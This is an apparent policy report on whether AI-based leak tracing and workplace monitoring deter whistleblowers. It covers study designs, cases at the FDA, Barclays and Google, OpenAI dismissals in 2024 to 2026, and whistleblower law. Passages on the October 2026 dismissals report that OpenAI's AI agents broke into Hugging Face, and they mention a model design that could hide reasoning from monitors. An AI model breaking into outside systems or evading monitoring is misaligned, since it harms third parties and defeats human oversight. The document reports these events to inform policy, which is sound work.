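The web studies don't set an upper or lower limit on how many AI researchers would be deterred by monitoring, because researchers have stronger reasons both to speak and to stay silent than Wikipedia readers have to read or avoid an article. A reader who avoids an article on dirty bombs loses almost nothing, and would almost certainly not have been punished for reading it. A researcher who stays silent may leave in place a danger she cares about a great deal, but if she speaks, she may lose her job and a fortune in equity.

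Critics can fairly object that AI researchers are unusually hard to deter because competitors want to hire them. The employee in the earlier example stood to lose $2 million. If a new employer replaced $1.5 million of that, the highest risk she would accept would rise from 10% to 40%, and she would speak up despite the new monitoring.

That argument is strongest for a researcher whose next employer does not mind that she took concerns to outsiders. A competitor with its own secrets might hesitate to hire someone known for doing so, even lawfully. Employees whose skills are in less demand or whose visas depend on their jobs have fewer alternatives. A company-wide average could hide a strong effect on these employees.

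A study could vary the threat of identification directly. Researchers might give employees at several developers the same written account of a dangerous test result, tell half of them that the company uses AI to trace disclosures and tell the other half that it does not search staff messages. They would then ask everyone whether they would report it, and to whom. Suppose 60% would report without the monitoring and 50% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group would need about

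7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 384 people

Recruiting a total of about 770 people would be difficult but possible across several companies. Participants would still only be predicting what they would do, as in Stoycheff's experiment.

Measuring actual reports would be much harder, because they are rare. If one employee in 100 normally made a serious safety report each year, and monitoring cut that to one in 200, a study would need about 4,700 people in each group by the same calculation. If a company of 3,000 people, roughly OpenAI's reported size, exempted a random half of its staff from monitoring, it would need about three years of reports to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. Finding no significant difference in a single year of hotline figures would therefore be very weak evidence that monitoring does not deter reports.

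## Earlier cases in which employer monitoring reached whistleblowers

Serious whistleblowing reports are too rare to study easily in large numbers, so individual cases are the best evidence of what employers do when their monitoring detects one. Investigators have documented two cases in detail, at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the British bank Barclays. A third, at Google, is closer to the AI industry but rests mostly on allegations.

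### The FDA and its scientists, 2010

From 2007, scientists in the FDA's medical devices center complained that managers were clearing unsafe cancer-detection devices for sale. They took their concerns to Congress, to President-elect Obama's transition team and to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

In March 2010 the New York Times described a dispute inside the FDA over a GE Healthcare scanner, citing scores of internal documents. GE's lawyers complained, and the FDA began looking for the source. FDA employees generally may not disclose a manufacturer's confidential information. *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department, found the agency's concern about such disclosures reasonable, largely because news reports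 had cited internal documents and agency scientists as sources.

Managers suspected Robert Smith, a medical officer, partly because the article quoted him. An audit after an earlier leak had also identified him as the only person who had opened certain files without a valid reason. On April 22, 2010, a contractor installed a program called Spector 360 on his work laptop without telling him.

According to the House Oversight Committee's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), the program captured the screen every five seconds and recorded every keystroke, including passwords. Contractors used a second program to copy hard drives and recover files that one scientist had deleted from a personal thumb drive. They then searched tens of thousands of screenshots by hand for the word "colonography," the reference numbers of device applications, and signs that Smith had ghostwritten reports for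 six named colleagues. Four of the six later came under monitoring too.

Spector 360 could not distinguish leaks from lawful complaints. It captured the scientists' messages to congressional staff and to their own lawyers, along with draft complaints to the OSC. In early June the contractors used two weeks of screenshots to write a report that classified people by their role in these communications. It listed Smith as a "primary" subject and a member of Congress as an "ancillary" one. Ruth McKee, the manager who had asked for the monitoring, testified that she "thought monitoring was fair game" and agreed that nobody had told her it was inappropriate to look at such messages.

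The HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that the FDA had set out to intercept messages to Congress, which were captured because the monitoring captured everything. The House Oversight Committee report called the surveillance unlawful to the extent that it covered messages to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, while the inspector general left that question to the courts. Senator Grassley, who co-sponsored the congressional report, was not a neutral party, because the FDA had captured messages from his own staff. But the two investigations found mostly the same facts.

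Oddly, the FDA tried to explain a past leak by recording what Smith did next. The lead contractor told the inspector general that a search of past activity would have found little, because people usually send such material through web email, which leaves few traces. Another contractor told the congressional investigators that he could have searched old messages on the FDA's own servers, but nobody did. The monitoring was probably worse for the scientists than a search of past activity would have been, since it recorded their complaints while they were still writing them.

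The inspector general's office had refused to investigate Smith on May 18, finding no evidence of a crime and noting that whistleblower law might apply to his disclosures. Six days later the FDA extended the monitoring to a second scientist. The inspector general's review records what happened to all five:

| Scientist | Monitoring began | What happened to the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Smith) | April 22, 2010 | On leave from July 7, 2010; appointment expired on July 31 |
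| 2 | May 24, 2010 | Off duty with pay from May 2011; service terminated that October |
| 3 | June 30, 2010 | Appointment not renewed in November 2010 |
| 4 | June 30, 2010 | Notice of removal in December 2010; temporary reappointment in February 2012 |
| 5 | June 30, 2010 | Still employed there in early 2014 |

Monitoring was not necessarily the only reason for these outcomes. Smith's managers had complained about his conduct for years and had tried to end his contract two years earlier. The FDA also concluded that some employees had sent confidential information outside the agency, and it apologized to several companies, but it never identified the newspapers' source. According to the House Oversight Committee report, the only disclosure found in the case of Paul Hardy, the second scientist the FDA monitored, was to Congress, and the law protects such disclosures.

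In May 2012 a printing contractor put about 80,000 pages of material from the monitoring on a public website, where it stayed for six days. It included the scientists' messages to Congress, the OSC and their lawyers. Six current and former employees had already sued. A federal court dismissed their case in September 2014. Enzler's *Complaint Against FDA for Whistleblower Retaliation Rejected* explains that the court did so because they had not first used the administrative process, and that it did not decide whether the FDA had retaliated.

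The case is better evidence that monitoring exposes whistleblowers than that it deters them. FDA staff saw a banner at every log-on with a general warning that they had no right of privacy, but these five still used their work computers to write to Congress. Other employees may have read the same banner and kept quiet, but neither investigation was designed to count them.

### The Office of Special Counsel's guidance

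The OSC began investigating the FDA's monitoring in February 2012. The National Whistleblower Center (2012), whose director represented the scientists, quoted Carolyn Lerner, the head of the OSC, as saying that monitoring emails to her office or to Congress "could dissuade employees from making important disclosures."

That June, Lerner sent every federal agency a two-page memo. She called monitoring "specifically designed to target protected disclosures" to the OSC or an inspector general "highly problematic." An agency risks a finding of retaliation if it deliberately targets an employee's complaint, or even a draft of it, or if it searches an employee's email simply because she made a protected disclosure. In a cover note on behalf of the White House budget office, *Office of Special Counsel Memorandum on Agency Monitoring Policies*, VanRoekel and Bershteyn (2012) urged agencies to make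 sure that monitoring did not "interfere with or chill" reporting.

The memo might not have prevented what happened at the FDA. Its warnings concern deliberate targeting, and the inspector general later found no sign that the FDA had aimed its software at messages to Congress or any other particular group. An agency that records everything and finds a complaint by accident can argue that it did not target the complaint. The memo also left out messages to Congress, and the congressional investigators asked the OSC to add them.

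The FDA's interim policy of September 2013 required senior approval, legal advice and a search narrowly limited in time and scope. But the House Oversight Committee objected in its report that officials could still read protected messages that turned up in an approved search.

The OSC updated its memo in February 2018. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) says it prompted OSC memos on monitoring and non-disclosure agreements. It had objected to Department of Energy posters that urged staff to report "insider threat" indicators without explaining that they could still blow the whistle. POGO had a direct interest in the issue because the FDA had captured Smith's emails to it. The OSC addressed its guidance to federal agencies, so it does not bind a private AI developer.

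### Barclays and the anonymous letters, 2016

On June 21, 2016, a member of Barclays' board received a letter signed by "John Q. Public," who claimed to represent a shareholder. The letter raised concerns about a recently hired employee and about how Jes Staley, the chief executive, had dealt with that person's past at a previous employer. Three days later, Barclays' New York office received a second anonymous letter, apparently from Barclays employees, that raised similar concerns.

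Staley wanted to know who had written the first letter. The *Final Notice* (2018) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority accepts that he believed the author was a former colleague outside the bank, acting out of malice. He feared a campaign that would make it harder to hire senior people. The bank's whistleblowing policy covered only employees, so he thought it did not protect the author. He did not try to identify who wrote the second letter because he recognized that the policy might cover it.

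On June 28 he asked the bank's security department to identify the letter's author. The next day senior colleagues, including the head of compliance, advised him against it, and he stopped. On July 8 the compliance department told him that the allegations about the hiring process looked unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the bank no longer considered the letter a whistleblower's report, but he did not check. On July 11 he told the security department that he had clearance to resume the search.

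The search collected very little. Security staff sent the envelope to a colleague in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where the postage was bought and how much it cost. They then tried to get video of the purchase. On August 3 they told Staley that they could not get it and had not identified the author. He asked whether there was any way to reply, and they told him there was not.

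There was no known search of staff email, and nobody is known to have lost a job. But Staley thought the same people had probably written both letters, so identifying who wrote the first could have exposed employees who wrote the second. The FCA faulted him for missing this risk and found that he had a conflict of interest, because one of the complaints was about him.

The board learned of the search in early 2017, investigated it and informed the regulators. In May 2018, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, fined Staley a combined £642,430. The fine, reduced because he settled early, was about 14% of his annual pay as calculated by the FCA. The FCA also announced that Barclays would have to tell both regulators, in its next three annual reports to them, about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

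New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $15 million in December 2018. Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018) describes an attempt to identify who wrote both letters, whereas the British notices found that Staley had pursued only the writer of the first. According to Retail Banker International's *Barclays fined $15m in US for trying to identify whistleblower*, the New York regulator nevertheless welcomed Staley's promise to oversee an independent whistleblowing function.

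### Google's dismissals of activists, 2019

Google fired five employee activists in late 2019, including Laurence Berland, an engineer who kept its services running, and Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer. The company said it was enforcing its data-security rules. It said that Berland had repeatedly broken them and that Spiers had abused her access to internal tools by creating a browser pop-up that reminded colleagues of their right to organize.

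The Google employees had a different explanation. Brightmine's *NLRB Files Complaint Against Google for Illegally Spying On, Firing Employees* lists what they protested, including Google's treatment of contract workers, its work for US Customs and Border Protection, and its hiring of a consultancy known for opposing unions. US labor law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. Such organizing is not whistleblowing as such, but the protest over border work resembles AI researchers' objections to how customers will use their models.

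After a year-long investigation, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces this law, filed a complaint against Google in December 2020. *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges* (Abril, 2020) reports that the NLRB accused Google of illegally spying on several workers involved in organizing and then illegally firing Berland and Spiers. The NLRB also accused the company of interrogating employees. Google replied that it supported protected labor rights but that these employees had committed "an unacceptable breach of a trusted responsibility" (KQED, *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*).

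The NLRB complaint shows what the agency believed after a year of investigation, but it does not prove that Google broke the law. WABE's *Google Illegally Fired And Spied On Workers Who Tried To Organize* explained that, unless Google settled, the case would go to an administrative judge, who could order the company to reinstate the two fired workers and give them back pay. Google disputed the reason for the dismissals more than the conduct behind them. Spiers created the pop-up, which she considered organizing and Google treated as a security offense.

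### How the searches spread

In all three cases the employer had a reason an outsider could accept, at least at first. The FDA had to protect manufacturers' secrets, Staley at Barclays thought he was defending an employee from a malicious stranger, and Google had data to secure. The searches then reached, or threatened to reach, people who had done something the law or the company's own policy might protect. This is clearest at the FDA, which expanded its monitoring from one scientist to five and chose whom to add partly by the scientists' contacts with each other. At Barclays, a search for an outsider could have led to employees.

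The people in charge also had a personal interest in the result. The FDA scientists had accused the managers of their own center, and officials of that center requested the monitoring and reviewed what it collected. Staley wanted to find the author of a letter that was partly about him. At Google, the activists had been protesting against management decisions. None of this requires bad faith, since a manager who sincerely believes that a critic is malicious will probably see the critic's messages as evidence of malice.

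Internal objections did not stop either of the two well-documented searches. Staley restarted his search within two weeks of agreeing to stop, and the FDA continued its own after its inspector general declined to investigate. In both cases, someone with the right expertise gave sensible advice but had no control over the search.

The FDA did not find the newspapers' source, and Barclays did not find the letter's author. The FDA's search still had serious consequences, because by then the agency had collected other things to hold against the scientists.

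### What a language model would change

The FDA's method could not have covered a whole workforce. A screenshot every five seconds produces 5,760 images per employee in an eight-hour day. If a contractor needs two seconds to check each image, he can review the screenshots of two and a half employees, so a company of 3,000 people would need 1,200 contractors. The FDA had to limit whom it watched, and it chose a man who had drawn attention to himself by complaining.

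A developer with a language model doesn't need to choose which employees to monitor. Monitoring everyone could be fairer to a conspicuous critic like Smith, but it would also collect protected messages from far more than five people. The FDA's contractors used two weeks of screenshots to map who was talking to whom about the disputed devices. A developer could use a model to make a similar map of everyone at the company who was worried about a launch, using messages that already exist.

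The Barclays letter would also be easier to investigate now. The security department tried to trace it from the envelope and got no further once it couldn't get the video. A language model could search company records for anyone who had discussed the facts in the letter. It might have found little at Barclays, since some of the allegations concerned events at another employer. But a letter to an AI developer's board about a failed safety test would probably match several internal documents, even if its author had written it at home and posted it from another city.

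Unlike the FDA's Spector 360 software, an AI model could be instructed to recognize messages to lawyers or regulators and leave them out of its results. The FDA's managers never asked their contractors to exclude such messages by hand, though, so this capability would help only at a company that chose to use it.

These cases cannot show how often monitoring reaches whistleblowers, because they became known only through unusual events. The FDA's program became public when the scientists sued. Barclays' board found out and went to the regulators, and a union filed charges on behalf of the workers Google had fired. If an employer finds a complaint by accident and quietly passes its author over for promotion, she may never learn why. The known cases are also biased in the other direction, because a search that catches a thief and harms nobody else is unlikely to lead to a congressional investigation.

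## Dismissals and open dissent at AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 OpenAI has dismissed at least six people whose departures could make colleagues wary of raising safety concerns. In the same period hundreds of its employees signed a public letter about the pace of AI development, former staff criticized the company under their own names, and people inside AI developers continued to talk to reporters. Fear has clearly not silenced everyone, but it is harder to tell how many people it has silenced and whether monitoring contributed.

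### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which was developing ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

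Aschenbrenner gave his version two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had shared it with board members. He said the company told him the memo was one reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. By his account, the leak was a planning document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

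Office politics could also explain the dismissal. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive a few months earlier. Colleagues on other teams could not easily tell whether Aschenbrenner had lost his job over a document, a memo or his ties to Sutskever. He was dismissed nearly two years before the first report of OpenAI's leak-tracing tool, and no public information connects him to it.

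In January 2026, in a case with no alleged leak, OpenAI dismissed a product policy executive. She had opposed the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted the company could keep teenagers away from it. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI had accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and the company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

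Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, and most of her colleagues probably could not either. Colleagues who accepted the company's account had no new reason to keep quiet, but those who believed her had just seen an opponent of a launch lose her job. That could deter them from speaking up even if they knew nothing about monitoring.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR, an independent research organization, to audit the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical point of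 contact. In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures and "breaking the trust essential to our work."

A week later the three published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Each also posted a short personal account, and the accounts describe quite different situations.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
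|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Whether people can follow a model's reasoning; contact with METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Tests for misaligned behavior; commitments between companies to keep models monitorable | He believes the three were putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | He coordinated with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
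| Wang | Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She had opened an executive's email | She had been trying to get rid of the access, and reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally. Its head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues add that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies while he worked on it.

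Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting work. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not. Her email program mixed the executive's inbox with her own, and she clicked on a sensitive message by accident. If her account is right, OpenAI did not need monitoring to discover what she had done, because she told the executive herself.

The three also denied a leak that many people at OpenAI had presumably been discussing. In September, The Information had published an article about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's latest model, that might make it harder to monitor. Researchers monitor such models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering, so a design that hides it would remove one of the main ways to catch dangerous behavior. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had not confirmed the claim and that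 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" for the risk of a race toward models that nobody can monitor.

Korbak and colleagues write that they were not the source and do not know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. That is plausible, but an investigator could easily suspect them first, because people who worry about a hidden technique might want the public to know about it. The two testers in the earlier worked example similarly drew suspicion by objecting in writing.

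OpenAI replied on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it never dismisses employees for raising concerns. It also said that an internal investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). In its statement, OpenAI praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas." The company told Forlini about a pattern of misconduct involving several violations of its rules on handling information.

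The two sides contradict each other most directly about METR. Korbak said OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal, while OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Both could be telling the truth if OpenAI objected to the channel he used or to some detail he shared, rather than to the contact itself. In that case, Korbak's defense that talking to METR was his job would not address OpenAI's objection. Neither side has published enough information to check this.

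### Personal phones and disappearing messages

More came out later in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones. The company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

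Disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence of leaking. Someone leaking model designs would want them, but so would a careful researcher who discusses security problems and worries about a stolen phone. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the employee can easily prove whether they contained secrets.

OpenAI clearly authorized some contact with Redwood. A letter of September 9 from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) describes METR and Redwood as independent auditing organizations to which OpenAI had provided information about the Hugging Face incident. In the letter, sent three weeks before the dismissals, the senator complained that OpenAI might have limited the audit and pressed the company to tell outside evaluators more. It is unclear whether the Signal chats with Greenblatt were related to the audit.

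OpenAI has not disclosed which rules each person broke, what information it thinks they shared or how the investigation began. There is also no public evidence on whether the company used a language model to read messages, search documents or choose whom to investigate. The reported evidence came from phones, which the leak-tracing tool is not reported to search. But a tool could have identified the three before anyone looked at a phone, a colleague could have reported them, or the company could have followed up on what Wang had told the executive. The public facts fit all of these possibilities, which would have very different implications for the question of surveillance.

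An inspection of personal phones could deter reporting even if no AI took part. In the earlier example, calling a regulator from a private phone had a 30% chance of success, and the employee still found it worth a 5% risk after monitoring began. If news about the phones leads her to put the risk at 8%, her expected gain becomes

0.30 × $400,000 − 0.08 × $2,000,000 = −$40,000

and she no longer calls. Nobody has reported that OpenAI looked for contact with regulators, and its policy allows such contact. She might still worry about what an investigator who was looking for something else would find.

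OpenAI had reasons to take insider threats seriously at the time. Free Press Journal reported that an OpenAI engineer was arrested the same month and accused of bugging an executive meeting room. He has pleaded not guilty. A company facing a possible spy and an unexplained leak will probably be less patient with informal habits than it was a year earlier, even if the employees mean well.

OpenAI may also have good reasons not to explain the dismissals. If the three did pass on model designs, a detailed public account could reveal those designs to competitors. Employers also often avoid discussing former employees because of the legal risk. But OpenAI could tell its remaining staff which kinds of conduct it punished without describing any design.

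Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13.

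The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers," a political description that does not fit either version of events very well. By their own account, Korbak and Balesni were doing assigned work with outsiders, and Wang opened an email by mistake. OpenAI says they broke rules on information. Neither side has described them as disclosing wrongdoing to someone who could act on it, though that does not settle whether the law protected them.

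The case bears more directly on reporting to outside evaluators, the route on which OpenAI's published policy was already the least clear. Evaluators depend on employees to answer questions fully and mention things they weren't asked about. If an engineer believes that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to METR, she may answer the next evaluator's questions narrowly and volunteer nothing. The evaluator then learns less, even though the engineer may never have considered whistleblowing.

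### How the dismissals could frighten those who stayed

Korbak and colleagues write that dismissals like theirs are "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past," and that former colleagues are now afraid to work in ways that were normal until recently. The dismissed employees probably know many people at the company and may well be right. But they are also defending their reputations, and they do not say in the letter how many colleagues are afraid or give an example of a concern that someone dropped.

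They attribute the fear to the suddenness of the dismissals, the unclear rules, the publicity and the rumors that followed, including one about a shared board-level memo that OpenAI had never raised with them. Their explanation does not involve surveillance. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." This is evidence, though from witnesses with a stake in the matter, that a dismissal can deter people without any monitoring.

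Wang went further in her own post, writing that the message to staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next." OpenAI rejects her interpretation of its motives, but colleagues who share it will behave as if it were true.

Employees complained of a chill at OpenAI well before these dismissals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who by then was campaigning for a right to warn the public, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Such a researcher does not fear being identified by software, because she has put her name on the paper and submitted it for approval.

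Dismissals and monitoring can also reinforce each other. The employee in the earlier example reports only if her overall risk of being identified and punished is below 10%. If the dismissals raise her estimate of the chance that the company would punish her once it identified her from 50% to 80%, she will report only if she puts the chance of being identified below 12.5%, down from 20%.

| Chance that the company identifies her | Risk before the dismissals | Risk after the dismissals | Does she still report? |
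|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 4% | Yes |
| 15% | 7.5% | 12% | No |

The dismissals frighten the employee, but they silence her only when monitoring is strong, and strong monitoring alone did not silence her. If fewer people at OpenAI reported concerns after October 2026, it would therefore be difficult to say how much of the drop came from the dismissals and how much from the monitoring, and there might not be a single answer.

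The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. A clear rule would help even if it were strict, because an employee who knows that Signal is forbidden can use an approved channel, while one who has to guess may avoid outsiders. The letter also asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to limit auditors. On September 12 Altman had promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. In its October 9 statement OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors.

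### The July 2026 petition

The largest public action by AI company staff in 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier," a letter published in July. Its signers called for the ability to slow the development of the most advanced models if progress becomes too fast. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed it, about one in ten if the company then had roughly 4,000 staff.

The July 2026 letter is weaker evidence against a chilling effect than it first appears, because signing it carried much less risk than signing the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the earlier letter withheld their names. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists the OpenAI leaders who signed the 2026 letter, including the company's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety. OpenAI also published a statement of support, saying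 it hoped to help the US government and other developers build the tools that pacing would require.

An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that her chief scientist also signed. Penney's theory that people follow what others visibly do would predict many signatures, since on some teams not signing may have felt more awkward than signing. The signers also asked for something the company said it wanted, and none of them had to disclose a secret. The letter shows that OpenAI staff can speak publicly about the dangers of AI in general, but it is little evidence of whether a signer would report that a particular launch was unsafe.

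Within three months of the petition, OpenAI had dismissed the researcher who coined the petition's key term. There is no evidence that she was dismissed because of the petition, and the company's support for it counts against that explanation. Still, her case illustrates that a company's tolerance of a public letter is weak evidence of how it treats private conversations.

A petition that management opposed would be better evidence. The petition that 1,800 Meta employees signed against the company's tracking software comes closer, and Meta changed its program more than once. In October 2026 Axios described organized pressure by staff at AI companies, which suggests that the dismissals that month had not ended collective dissent. Employees who act together are partly protected by their numbers, because a company can dismiss three researchers and continue its work but could not dismiss 394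 without seriously damaging itself. A single employee who knows about a failed test lacks this protection unless she finds others who will speak, and monitoring may discourage her from looking for them.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

According to the House Democrats' letter, which draws on New York Times reporting, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to be done quickly so the models could ship on time.

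This is better evidence of candor than the petition, because the two criticized their own company's practice to people who could punish them. OpenAI's reported monitoring of staff did not stop them, and no public account suggests that the company punished them.

They were also right that better monitoring of the models might have given the company time to prevent the breach. OpenAI announced in October that when it replayed the July events, its new systems for monitoring models flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. However, a replay is easier than a live test because the engineers already know what they need to catch.

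The executives' reply could deter future reports for a reason other than fear. An employee who learns that a correct warning changed nothing will think her own is less likely to work, and so will accept less risk to give one. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August 31 answer to an earlier letter from Casar. Most employees may not have known that anyone had objected until reporters found out.

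### People who resign and people who stay

Much of the open criticism of AI developers has come from former employees. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He joined Anthropic later that month. Several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026. Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic and later testified about the dangers of AI.

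These people took real risks, but not the same ones as an employee who wants to stay. Someone who has resigned can no longer be fired. In 2024 OpenAI also dropped its threat to cancel vested equity, so departing employees there can criticize the company and keep their vested shares, although they lose any that have not vested. Their remaining risks are a lawsuit over confidential information and the reaction of future employers. Leike's quick move suggests that a competitor will sometimes welcome a well-known critic, but a junior researcher may not find a new job as easily.

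Leak tracing can hardly deter a person who criticizes a company under her own name, because she has already identified herself. The same applies to the petition's named signatories and to the two employees who warned executives directly. Their speech is evidence about fear of punishment, but it is poor evidence about the effect of monitoring, which mainly threatens people who want to report something without being identified.

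That threat could even cause resignations. An employee who thinks she cannot report anonymously may decide that the only safe way to speak is to leave first. The number of outspoken former employees would then rise, even though dissent had become harder inside the company. The company also loses someone who could have recognized the next problem. Her knowledge starts to go out of date once she leaves, which matters in an industry that replaces its leading models every few months.

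Coxon's case cannot show whether this happened at Anthropic. That would require knowing whether he had tried internal channels or considered speaking anonymously, and what he believed about the company's insider-risk monitoring. People who resign could usefully answer such questions in public, since they risk less by doing so than those who stay.

### Why reporters still find sources

Unnamed sources have continued to talk to reporters since Palazzolo described OpenAI's leak-tracing tool in February 2026. Someone told The Information about Astra in September. Someone also told the Wall Street Journal about the October dismissals, and Korbak and colleagues write that they were not the source. In November, Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for her article about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

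Some of these sources may not have been dissenters. An executive who wants to explain a dismissal can speak to a newspaper anonymously, and has nothing to fear from the security team if the company has approved the conversation. Other sources may be former employees, investors or contractors. But they are unlikely to all fall into these groups, so the reported tool has almost certainly not stopped employees from talking to the press.

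It could have stopped most of them without anyone outside noticing. Suppose 100 employees know about a dangerous test result, and each has a 10% chance of telling a reporter. On average ten will talk. If monitoring cuts each person's chance to 2%, on average only two will, but the probability that at least one talks is still

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

if they decide independently. The story probably appears in either case, although four out of five potential sources have gone silent. Readers would see an article with fewer sources, and they could not tell whether the others were afraid or the reporter had simply stopped calling people.

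The result changes when few people know the secret. If only nine employees have seen the test result, monitoring lowers the probability that at least one talks from about 61% to about 17%. The probability could fall further, because monitoring would also make each of the nine easier to identify than someone in a group of 100. Reporters could therefore keep hearing about widely known disputes while missing many stories about closely held dangers, without knowing it. A developer that is worried about leaks also has good reason to show its most alarming test results to very few people.

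## What whistleblower law protects and where monitoring escapes it

Whether the law protects an employee who reports a dangerous model depends on her job, the kind of problem she reports and whom she tells. US whistleblower statutes mostly forbid her employer to punish her, and rarely prevent it from finding out who she is.

The table compares the main rules. The last row describes a bill, not a law in force.

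| Rule | Who may report | About what | To whom | Remedy | Limit on identifying the whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | Violations of law | Government, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Lawsuit; fine of up to $10,000 | None stated |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for certain AI risks | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53's transparency rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuit; early court order; legal fees | None stated, though large developers must offer an anonymous channel |
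| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | None stated |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations | The SEC | Action by the SEC | Possibly, if the search impedes a report |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud; violations of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | None stated |
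| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | National remedies and penalties | Yes, a duty of confidentiality |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Violations of federal law; AI dangers; security lapses | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | None stated |

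### California's general law and SB 53

Most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, called it the most important existing protection for staff at these companies. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the law has been broken, but the section does not help her if her employer's conduct is dangerous but legal.

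SB 53 narrowed that gap partly by making more conduct illegal. A large developer now breaks state law if it ignores its own published safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Employees in any job can report such a violation under section 1102.5. For example, an accountant who learns that the company misstated a test result could tell the attorney general.

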